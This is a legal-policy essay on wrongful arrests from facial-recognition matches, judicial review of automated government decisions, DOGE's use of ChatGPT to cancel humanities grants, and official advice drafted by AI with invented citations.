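An officer does not need to be sure of any of this before making an arrest. Probable cause can exist even if the suspect is more likely innocent than guilty, and the Supreme Court has refused to give it a percentage. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom admitted to owning it, and the Court held that police could arrest any of them. The Court relied partly on the inference that people travelling together in a small car with drugs are probably committing the crime together, so the case does not show that a one in three chance is enough by itself. Eleven strangers who look alike have no such link. On the figures above, a match alone falls well short of probable cause.

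### Why a line-up adds so little

Corroboration can quickly raise a 9% chance that a candidate is the culprit. Suppose the police know that the culprit drives a model of car that one adult in fifty drives. On average, 0.2 of the ten innocent people on the list will drive one, so a candidate who drives one has about a 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%, chance of being the culprit. The car is good evidence because looking like the culprit does not make anyone more likely to drive that model.

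A photo line-up doesn't have this independence. In an American line-up, the witness typically sees a photograph of the suspect and five of other people. If police suspect an innocent person because of a tip, for example, that person should look no more like the culprit than the other five do, and a witness who guesses will pick them about one time in six. But after a face search, an innocent suspect is in the line-up because they look more like the culprit than almost anyone else in the database. A witness with a good memory may pick them because of that resemblance.

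Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit out of a line-up 80% of the time and a close lookalike 60% of the time. If the police held a separate line-up for each of the eleven candidates, they could expect 0.8 correct picks and six wrong ones. A pick would be right about 12% of the time, hardly better than the 9% chance that each candidate was the culprit before the line-ups. These percentages are invented too, but the result will be similar whenever the witness is nearly as likely to pick a lookalike as the culprit.

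The usual safeguards do not solve this. An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect cannot give the witness hints, but the lookalike still looks like the culprit. A different photograph of the same person is a slightly better test because the lighting or angle might have caused the resemblance, but the resemblance will often persist. The civil liberties group ACLU (2024) noted in a court brief that Detroit's police chief had accepted that "it is possible to taint the photo lineup" in this way. A line-up is more useful for clearing people, because the police have a good reason to stop if the witness says the candidate is not the culprit.

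### *Woodruff*: a match, a line-up and a warrant

The police chief was responding to the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in February 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the investigation. A man told police that he had spent several hours with a woman he did not know. He said that a man from a car she got into then robbed him at gunpoint and drove off in his car. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station. The detective, LaShauntia Oliver, took images of her from the station's video and requested a facial recognition search.

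The image was not high-definition, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff, and two colleagues reviewed and confirmed his choice, but there was no evidence of how he had made it. Another detective then put a 2015 photograph of Woodruff into a line-up, and the victim picked her. He said he recognised her from the hours they had spent together, but he had also told police that the woman might have drugged him and that he had passed out.

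Oliver read Woodruff's criminal record and applied for an arrest warrant. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it. Five people had now endorsed the identification, including the two who had confirmed the match, but the evidence was still that Woodruff looked like the woman in the video.

Police could have checked the match against better evidence. The day before the line-up, they had arrested a man driving the stolen car. They showed him a picture of the woman, and he said she was a Facebook friend called Trinidad. The victim had given the same name. Finding that account would have tested the match, because a wrongly matched woman would be unlikely to own it. Woodruff's record also mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm, and Oliver had seen none on the woman in the video. Woodruff's lawyers argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her home would have settled the question.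 She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had described a woman with a slim build.

Oliver realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, but by then it was hard to correct. She told a superior, who instructed her to ask a few questions about Woodruff's whereabouts. She could not reach the prosecutor's office. She told the magistrate that police had the wrong person, and the magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Had Oliver checked before seeking the warrant, she could have decided on her own not to pursue Woodruff. Woodruff went free at seven that evening and was treated in hospital for contractions. Two days after the arrest, Oliver applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records without mentioning the pregnancy or the tattoo. The charges against Woodruff remained until 7 March.

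In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy decided the case for Oliver without a trial, which a judge can do when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. A warrant approved by a magistrate normally defeats a claim for false arrest. When someone argues that the warrant application did not show probable cause, the judge looks only at what was written in it, so the drive to Woodruff's house was irrelevant. Levy also found that Woodruff's lawyers had cited no applicable law requiring a detective who knew of no evidence of innocence to investigate further. Both sides had already agreed to drop the city from the case.

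Levy could not rule on whether the face search had spoiled the line-up, because neither party argued that it had. The ACLU had made that argument and concluded that the warrant lacked probable cause, but Woodruff's lawyers told the court that they were not adopting it. Levy discussed the argument at length, with obvious sympathy, and called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". Because she did not rule on it, *Woodruff* is weak authority for the view that a match and a line-up together amount to probable cause. Detroit's police no longer seek warrants on that combination alone.

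Even with that argument, Woodruff might not have won any money. Levy noted that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity, because nobody had cited an earlier case similar enough to warn her.

### *Killinger*: an arrest despite identity papers

Oliver had no clear sign that she had the wrong person until after the arrest, but Officer Richard Jager of Reno, Nevada, allegedly had several when he made his. In September 2023, the Peppermill casino's software reported that Jason Killinger, a UPS driver on a break, was a "100% match" for a man the casino had banned for sleeping there, and Jager arrested Killinger on the spot.

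Killinger says he offered Jager several forms of identification, a pay stub and his vehicle registration, and was accused of getting a fake licence through a friend at the motor vehicle department. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes footage from the officer's body camera, so part of the story does not depend on Killinger's word. In it, Jager says a reasonable person would conclude that the software, the casino's pictures and the driving licence photo all pointed to one man with two names. He treated these as separate reasons, but all of them were based on Killinger's face. Jager also said that Killinger might have a doppelgänger. Fingerprints proved Killinger's identity after what the report describes as half a day in detention.

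In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du ruled that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest. The local report does not give her reasons, but a likely one is the lack of similar earlier cases. Immunity on that ground would not mean that the arrest was lawful. In *Kuehl v. Burtis* (1999), another federal appeals court refused immunity to an officer who made an arrest without a warrant and ignored plain evidence of innocence. Levy considered *Kuehl* in *Woodruff* but did not find it helpful, because Oliver had not known of any such evidence. Killinger's papers make his case much more like *Kuehl*. But *Kuehl* does not bind judges in Nevada, and an officer who suspects a forgery may not see the papers as plain evidence of innocence. That suspicion was a reason to check the licence before taking Killinger to jail, particularly since the offence was trespassing and nobody was in danger.

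Killinger is still suing Jager after Du's ruling, alleging excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence. No court has found any of these claims proved. Du also allowed him to add the city as a defendant. The casino had already paid him an undisclosed sum to settle a separate claim. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since backed him.

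### *Osorio*: a match and nothing else

The claimant in the third case, Alain Vizcay Osorio, has had more success so far. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, was looking for someone who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Osorio alleges that Kilmer identified him solely through facial recognition and failed to investigate properly. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the cheque was presented. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

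In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit or, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. This wording overstates what the software does, because a face search doesn't determine whether someone committed a crime, but the ruling is consistent with the arithmetic above.

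Kentucky and Michigan are in the same federal circuit, so Meredith and Levy worked under the same appeals court. Their rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, including that Kilmer had nothing but the match. Levy had evidence from both sides, including a line-up. Meredith also ruled on whether the police had relied too much on the software, a question Woodruff's lawyers had declined to raise.

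The judges seem to differ on immunity. Levy looked for an earlier case about facial recognition or something close to it. Meredith apparently thought it was already clear enough that police need evidence that a particular person committed a crime, whatever tool they use. This same question of how broadly to describe a right divided the judges in the Michigan unemployment cases. Meredith's view is stronger when the match is the only evidence, because any competent officer knows, without a precedent about software, that looking like a suspect is not enough to justify an arrest.

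How much *Osorio* will help other people is uncertain. Kilmer can appeal the immunity ruling before any trial, and the evidence may show that he checked more than Osorio alleges. The ruling also covers only an uncorroborated match. A detective can hold a line-up so that the match no longer counts as uncorroborated, and a court would then have to decide the question that Levy left open.

### What the warrant application leaves out

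Osorio's case is also about what Kilmer told the judge who issued the warrant. An officer who obtains a warrant normally has a defence, but loses it by misleading the judge. Under the test Levy applied, the claimant must show that the officer made false statements or left out facts, either deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The false statements or omissions must also have been material. A court decides this by deleting what was false, adding what was missing, and asking whether the corrected application would still have shown probable cause.

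Woodruff's argument that Oliver should have mentioned her tattoo failed this test. Levy thought that mentioning it might have been best practice, and that leaving it out may have been negligent. But the tattoo's absence from the video did not rule Woodruff out, because it could have been small, faded or out of view. There was also no evidence that Oliver had been reckless. Oliver could not have disclosed the pregnancy because she did not know about it, so here too an officer who investigates less has less to disclose.

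Hiding that an identification came from software is a much more serious omission than leaving the tattoo out of Oliver's application. With the tattoo added, that application would still have had the line-up as evidence. If Kilmer had only a match, an honest account of it would take away the only evidence that Osorio was the man at the bank. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have followed if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

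An Ohio appeals court has been less demanding. In *State v. Tolbert*, a Cleveland homicide detective used a face match to get a search warrant for an apartment. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, the detective concealed the face search and told the judge there had been an "identification". The trial judge excluded the evidence, but the appeals court reversed the decision in September 2025. *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant* reports that the appeals court found no violation of Tolbert's right to a truthful application, and criticises it for overlooking how little these searches are regulated. The dispute continues, and NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, filed a brief in April. *Tolbert* concerns evidence in a criminal trial, not damages, but judges in both kinds of case ask whether the full facts would have changed the decision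 to issue the warrant.

Dillon's lawsuit against the City of Jacksonville Beach will have to deal with this test if it challenges the warrant. Dillon lives in Fort Myers, about 300 miles from the scene of the offence. The ACLU argues that the police relied too heavily on AI, and *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (Waagmeester, 2026) reports that the arrest came eight months after what the ACLU calls a "faulty facial recognition match". No court has ruled on these allegations. But if the police did have eight months, they can hardly claim that they had no time to ask where Dillon was on the day of the offence.

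Suppose a warrant application in a case like Dillon's states only that software found a 93% match. A magistrate who does not know how the scores work could easily take this as near certainty. A fuller application would explain that the score is not a probability, that the search returned other candidates, and that the suspect lives at the other end of the state. Without other evidence, it probably would not show probable cause. If it also stated that a witness had picked the suspect from a line-up, the result would depend on whether the magistrate understood where the line-up photograph came from.

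The officer's state of mind could still defeat the claim. A detective is at least reckless if they know what the score means and let the magistrate misunderstand it. But a detective who honestly believes that a score of 93% means a 93% chance that the match is correct has only been careless, which is not enough under this test. The claimant would then do better to challenge the department for letting someone who did not understand the scores use them to obtain warrants.

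### Whether a "lead only" rule sets the standard

Many police departments have a rule that a face match is only an investigative lead. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence has such a rule, and it does not allow a match alone to establish someone's identity. If Kilmer relied on nothing else, he broke his department's rule.

That alone would not make the arrest unconstitutional. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), police arrested a man for driving with a suspended licence when state law required them to give him a summons instead. The Supreme Court held that the arrest was constitutional because the officers had probable cause. It had also held in *Davis v. Scherer* (1984) that officials do not lose immunity just because they violated a regulation. One reason for this approach is that the Constitution would otherwise mean something different in every town. Another is that departments would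 have less incentive to write strict rules if every breach led to damages.

Some departments try to limit the consequences of a violation in the rule itself. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police a model policy on facial recognition under which a proven violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. A federal judge need not treat such a clause as limiting what the Constitution requires, but the clause makes it harder to argue that the department meant to promise the public anything.

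The rule is still useful as evidence. A detective whose department has told him that a match cannot establish identity will struggle to claim he thought otherwise, so it is more likely that he was reckless if he left the source of the identification out of a warrant application. The rule also shows that the risk was well known in the profession, which would matter in a country, such as Canada, where police owe suspects a duty of care.

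A "lead only" rule requires an officer to find other evidence but does little to define how strong that evidence must be. A line-up built around the match would satisfy many such rules. In Woodruff's case, the police followed up the lead and still made a false arrest.

### When the city is liable

To win against Reno itself, Killinger has to prove that the arrest violated the Constitution, a question Jager's immunity leaves open, and that the city's own conduct caused the violation. Training is the central issue, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026).

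Few claimants meet the test of deliberate indifference, which the Supreme Court applied to training in *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989). They normally have to show that the city knew of a pattern of similar violations and did nothing. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), a man had spent 14 years on death row after New Orleans prosecutors withheld a blood test that pointed to his innocence. Courts had overturned four convictions in the previous ten years because the same office withheld evidence, but the Supreme Court found those cases not similar enough because none involved that kind of scientific evidence.

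According to Our Town Reno, Jager has said that the department had made many arrests based on facial recognition. Killinger's lawyers can now investigate those earlier arrests, which may help them prove a custom. But they would still need to show that some of the arrests were unlawful, and people whom police arrest by mistake for trespassing and release the same day may never complain. Reno could then say that it knew of no pattern, as could a police force that never audits its warrant records.

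There is an exception when the need for training is obvious. The Court's example in *Canton* was giving officers guns without teaching them when they may shoot. Facial recognition is a less extreme case, but the argument has some force. An untrained officer will naturally take "100% match" literally, as Jager apparently did. Correcting this would take little training, and a department that regularly acts on matches from casinos or shops has good reason to expect the mistake. But courts have rarely applied the exception, and Reno could answer that any officer should know, without special training, to look at a man's identity papers.

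The law on immunity could also protect cities indirectly. In *Arrington-Bey v. Bedford Heights* (2017), the Sixth Circuit held that a city cannot be deliberately indifferent to a right that was not yet clearly established. Under that approach, if an officer is immune because no earlier case dealt with face matches, a training claim against the city will usually fail too. The ruling applies in Michigan and Kentucky but does not bind the court in Nevada. Where it applies, people arrested before the courts have settled the law may be unable to hold either the officer who misunderstood the match or the city that never explained it liable, because the technology was new.

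## Judicial review: did the official decide and inquire enough?

Someone who cannot get damages from an officer or a city may still be able to have a decision set aside through judicial review. The judge asks whether the official found out enough, kept an open mind and really made the decision. Nobody has to prove that the official was careless, and qualified immunity is no defence. The courts developed these tests for ministers who relied on civil servants and on one another. They apply fairly easily to officials who rely on software, but it is much harder to prove what happened in the few seconds before an official clicked "approve".

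### Sufficient inquiry

In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan. He could do this only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside*, the House of Lords held the order unlawful because the education secretary had too little material to reach that view. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

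Under this duty, the official chooses how far to inquire, and a court steps in only if no reasonable official could have thought they knew enough. In 2014 the High Court used that approach to reject a claim that the government should have consulted more widely on where to rebury Richard III. Australia's High Court suggested in *SZIAI* (2009) that a decision may be unlawful if the official failed to make an obvious inquiry about a critical fact that was easy to establish.

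If the caseworker approves the £1,900 demand in five seconds, the speed alone does not breach the duty. Five seconds may be enough if a colleague has already compared the payslips with the system's figures. If nobody has, and the payslips are in the file, the caseworker has skipped an obvious inquiry about the fact the debt depends on. No document in the file can confirm a fraud score, so a judge might expect the caseworker to check the score's inputs and look for other evidence.

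An official who reads only a summary also risks missing information the law requires them to consider, which can make the decision invalid. In *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister approved a grant of land after reading a departmental summary that left out a mining company's information about the location of its uranium deposit. The High Court accepted that ministers may rely on summaries. But the law required this minister to consider the omitted information, so his decision was invalid even though he didn't know the information existed. The same reasoning should apply when a language model writes the summary. Honest ignorance defeats many claims for misfeasance, but it doesn't make this kind of decision valid.

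### Surrendered and fettered discretion

Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose between several outcomes. They surrender it if they let somebody else choose. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that Parliament had given to the housing minister.

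Officials may have a policy, but they fetter their discretion if they follow it so rigidly that no argument could change the result. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and a company that had spent millions on cheaper gas cylinders objected. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

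An agency may therefore tell its staff to start from a system's recommendation, but it breaks the law if they follow the recommendation whatever the claimant tells them. Staff could approve a recommendation in five seconds in either case, so a better test is how they respond when a claimant sends in new evidence. The agency's rules on disagreeing with the system also matter. A rule like the one proposed in Michigan, under which staff needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the computer, comes close to unlawfully fettering their discretion.

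These bans protect only discretion. Whether a claimant received £1,900 too much is a question of fact, and the caseworker has no discretion about the answer. Discretion arises later, for example in deciding whether to recover the money from someone who is seriously ill.

### Reasoned decisions in the United States

American judges reviewing a federal agency's decision focus on the agency's explanation. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the highway safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts after learning that most manufacturers would fit belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court set the decision aside, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data, explain its choice and address the important aspects of the problem. It must also defend the decision on the grounds it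 gave at the time, even if its lawyers later think of better ones.

This test is less suited to the five-second approval, because the judge reads the explanation and has no particular reason to check how long the official took. An official who approves a recommendation without reading it could pass if the software supplied good reasons, while a careful official who writes one vague line could fail. As language models get better at writing reasons, a good explanation becomes weaker evidence that anyone thought about the case.

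### *Pintarich*: whether a decision needs a mind

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer wanted to hold the Australian tax office to a computer-generated letter. Pintarich owed a large sum in tax and interest, and had asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer entered some details into a template system and did not check the resulting letter, which offered to accept about $839,000 and described the figure as including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

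Two of the three judges on the Federal Court's appeal bench agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with the way agencies work, and that complex decisions made without human thought were becoming ordinary. He judged the letter by how it would look to someone outside the agency. It came from the tax office and stated a figure, and the taxpayer had acted on it.

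Kerr has the stronger argument about fairness. Under the majority's rule, an agency can disown a mistake that favours a citizen by showing that no official was paying attention. The rule is more useful to someone facing a false debt, who can argue that a demand no official had read has no legal force. But it could leave that person without a "decision" to challenge under statutes that allow review only of decisions.

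The High Court refused to hear an appeal, so the majority's view stands. It does not apply where Parliament has provided that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, as Australia's migration and social security laws do for some decisions. Elsewhere, it casts doubt on whether automated decisions are lawful. In New South Wales, the fines agency had used software to order banks to hand over debtors' money. Barristers advised the state's Ombudsman that the fully automated orders were unlawful because the statute required a person to be satisfied that the conditions were met. By the time the Ombudsman published this advice in 2021, the agency had assigned a staff member to authorise the orders from a list. On the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich*, that would help only if the staff member reached some conclusion about the orders and did not merely release them.

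### *SCHUFA*: when the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered whether a company that supplies a score can itself be making the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a low score for a woman, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her roughly how its scoring worked but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

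In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The EU court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody could give the woman a proper explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

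*SCHUFA* removes much of the benefit of adding a human who always agrees with an automated score. It does not ban such scores, because the regulation allows automated decisions where a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, and a public agency can often point to such a law or ask for one. The agency then has to defend the system openly as the decision-maker.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public body within weeks. The national employment service had planned to use an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, with advisers making the final choice. A lower court had thought the advisers' role was enough to avoid the restriction. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for the lower court to find out how far the estimate determined what the advisers did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a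 case about a refused mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month, the EU court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated system used their data.

The two approaches are compatible because they answer different questions. *Pintarich* concerns whether an official used a statutory power, and under it an output that nobody considered is no decision at all. Under *SCHUFA*, which concerns who must explain and justify an automated result, an output can be the decision even though a human acted on it. *SCHUFA* is more useful to someone harmed by an unread recommendation, because that person does not have to prove what was in the official's mind.

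### Automation bias as a legal error

Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that automation bias can lead officials to break these rules in three ways. First, an official who trusts a prompt too much may fail to learn the facts, which breaches the *Tameside* duty. Second, an official who follows prompts without thinking may fetter their discretion. Third, an official may overlook a relevant factor because the system left it out, or use a score for a decision it was not designed for. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, add that an official may improperly delegate a decision to the company that wrote the software.

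The argument seems right in principle, though courts had not yet applied it when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote. Zerilli and colleagues looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in six countries and found that fairness problems from automation bias had not been a major concern in any of them.

Zerilli and colleagues recommend that where a machine is clearly better at part of a task, the agency should effectively bar staff from interfering with its output. This may well reduce errors, and it raises no legal problem for a calculation, which involves no discretion. But if the statute gives an official a choice, the rule against fettering forbids an instruction never to depart from the machine's output. The agency would need Parliament to change the statute before it could give that instruction.

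### Proving that nobody looked

Kazim and Tomlinson separate cases by what the claimant has to prove. If a refusal letter does not address a medical report, the claimant can point to the omission, and the judge need not ask whether a computer caused it. Proof is much harder when the complaint is that staff have come to depend on the system, for example when every case flagged as high-risk ends in refusal. Officials rarely admit to this, and the best evidence is data on how often they depart from the recommendation, which the agency may not collect or publish.

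Even with the data, the rate of agreement means little unless the claimant also knows the system's error rate, which somebody has to measure independently. Suppose officials accept 99% of recommendations. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, careful officials would also accept 99%. If 10% are wrong, the officials are accepting at least nine out of every ten errors. Computer logs showing how long each file was open may be easier to get than an error rate.

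Courts disagree about whether a short decision time shows that an official did not properly consider a case. In *Carrascalao* (2017), an Australian minister cancelled two men's visas after having at most 43 minutes to consider hundreds of pages of material on both cases. The Federal Court inferred that he had not properly considered the cases and set the decisions aside. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), an American appeals court heard that a member of the immigration appeals board had decided over 50 cases in a day, or about one every ten minutes. It refused to infer that the member had not reviewed the cases. American courts presume that officials do their jobs properly, and since *United States v. Morgan* (1941) they have been reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision.

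A five-second approval is a much stronger case than either, if the claimant can obtain the log. But the official may still have decided properly in five seconds if a colleague had prepared the file, so the court would also need to know who else had looked at it.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, were cancelled within days. The grants were worth over $100 million, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The notices carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) later established how the cancellations had happened.

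The agency's staff had first rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office. Neither had experience in government or in judging humanities projects. Fox took grants that staff had rated as unconnected to DEI and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

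ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets used to choose grants for cancellation. Judge Colleen McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons because it inferred that the men wanted them. That is possible but untested, and asking whether something relates "at all" to a vague idea will produce many positive answers anyway.

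McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, but he noticed that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that grants with no DEI component should continue, and added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then drafted the notices, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an outside email account. McDonald's noticing the errors made no difference because he had no real power to act on them. Better checking of ChatGPT's answers would not have saved every grant either, since DOGE also cancelled grants for having been awarded under President Biden, even when it had not marked them as DEI.

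In May 2026 McMahon ruled that DOGE had made the decision, that no statute allowed it to, and that McDonald's signature was a "fig leaf". Her ruling resembles the English rule against surrendering discretion, although she reached it by asking whether DOGE had any legal authority. McDonald had testified that he was "the final decider", and McMahon rejected this without a trial, which gives the government an argument on appeal. Her other findings, that the cancellations violated free speech and discriminated by race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics, depend less on who decided.

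The government tried to blame the software for the classifications, but Judge McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. Once officials adopt an AI system's classifications, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes, so an agency cannot escape a constitutional claim by showing that it never checked them.

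But the ruling does not settle how much checking *State Farm* requires. McMahon did not decide the claims about reasoned decision-making, because the claimants had already won and recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear those claims. The claimants would have had a strong case on these facts, since nobody read the applications and McDonald himself could not defend some of the reasons.

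The litigation also shows how little an official record can reveal. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. When McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations in July 2025, she did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she ruled in December that the record was incomplete, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents the next month. The claimants' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. Without that testimony, the record would have shown little more than a letter from the official whom Congress had put in charge. A person challenging one benefits decision will rarely have lawyers who can obtain such testimony. The government appealed in July 2026.

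### A fresh decision instead of compensation

A court that finds a decision unlawful usually cancels it and sends the matter back to the official, because the statute gave the choice to the official rather than the judge. The official may then reach the same result lawfully. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court rejected an order by the financial regulator because the regulator's reasons were wrong. The regulator made the same order again for different reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

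English courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. If the payslips confirm the £1,900 debt, the caseworker's failure to read them will probably not help the claimant. Claimants in England also cannot get damages for an unlawful decision without a separate ground, such as negligence, misfeasance or a breach of human rights. The American statute that lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions similarly excludes money damages.

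How much a claimant gains depends on what the unlawful decision did. If it took money, as the Robodebt demands did, the agency generally has to repay the money. If it refused a benefit, the claimant gets another chance to receive it.

The humanities ruling falls between the two. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and not to move the money elsewhere on the same grounds, but expressly did not order it to pay. Claims for payment under a federal contract generally belong in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims. The same limit appeared in another dispute in August 2026. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the judges stopped the freeze but said agencies could not be forced to pay out the grants. Withdrawing a cancellation notice formally restores the grant, but it does not restore opportunities that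 claimants gave up while relying on the award. Nicole Jenkins of Howard University, one of the humanities claimants, said she had arranged leave and passed up other fellowships because she was counting on hers.

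## Written advice with invented sources

The DOGE staff who cancelled humanities grants asked ChatGPT for a reason of under 120 characters each time. Other officials and contractors have used AI models to draft whole briefings, policies and reports, some of which have cited studies, a court ruling and a football match that never existed. Text like this needs different checks from a score, which is a single claim that an agency can test only over many cases. A page of text may contain twenty claims of different kinds. A reader can check most of them one by one, though some take a minute and others take a day.

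Small error rates also add up across a page. If a page makes 20 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Roughly a third of such pages would contain a mistake, even though a reader who checked one claim would nearly always find it correct.

### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

Suppose a council officer asks a model whether text reminders would help tenants who fall behind on rent. The model writes the following, in which every detail is invented:

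> The council began 412 eviction cases last year, 18% more than the year before. The Tenancies Act requires a written warning 28 days before any court claim. Harlow and Singh (2022) found that text reminders reduced rent arrears by 30%. Reminders could therefore prevent about 120 evictions a year.

| Claim | Check | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The council began 412 cases, up 18% | Look up both years' totals in the council's records | 5 minutes |
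| The Act requires 28 days' written warning | Read the current section on the official legislation website, with its exceptions | 10 minutes |
| Harlow and Singh (2022) exists | Find the paper in a library database and open it | 2 minutes |
| The study found a 30% reduction | Read the results, and see which tenants took part and for how long | 30 minutes |
| Reminders would prevent about 120 evictions | Test the reasoning, and compare the study's tenants with the council's | 1 hour |
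| Nothing important is missing | Look for other studies, and ask housing staff what the paragraph overlooks | Half a day |

The first three checks take 17 minutes and would expose an invented study. But even if the study is real and did find a 30% reduction in arrears, the last sentence is wrong. Its arithmetic is right (30% of 412 is about 124), but it applies a figure about arrears to evictions. A text may help a tenant who forgot to pay, but it will do little for one who has lost a job and owes six months' rent.

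Omissions are even harder to find. For example, the council may have tried reminders three years ago and stopped because half the phone numbers were out of date. If the advice leaves this out, checking each sentence will not reveal it.

The two-minute check only works if the reader opens the source itself. In 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a plan for its schools that cited at least 15 nonexistent sources. One was a film called *Schoolyard Games*, a made-up example from a university style guide that showed students how to format a reference. Anyone who searched for the title would have found the citation online and might have stopped there.

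### The health department's missing evidence

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services published new conditions for its grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Recipients had to teach "body literacy", which the department described as understanding how a healthy body works. Its notices cited seven articles in support. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for grant recipients who sued, could not find five of the articles as cited. Two seemed to be completely made up, and the other three resembled articles from different journals.

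The real articles did not support the department's claims either, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The department cited one on how adolescents make decisions about sex, but the article was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners.

In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the pattern in the citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but made no finding that anyone had used AI. He did not need to, because the American rule of reasoned decision-making requires an agency to have support for its policy, whether a person or an AI wrote the footnotes.

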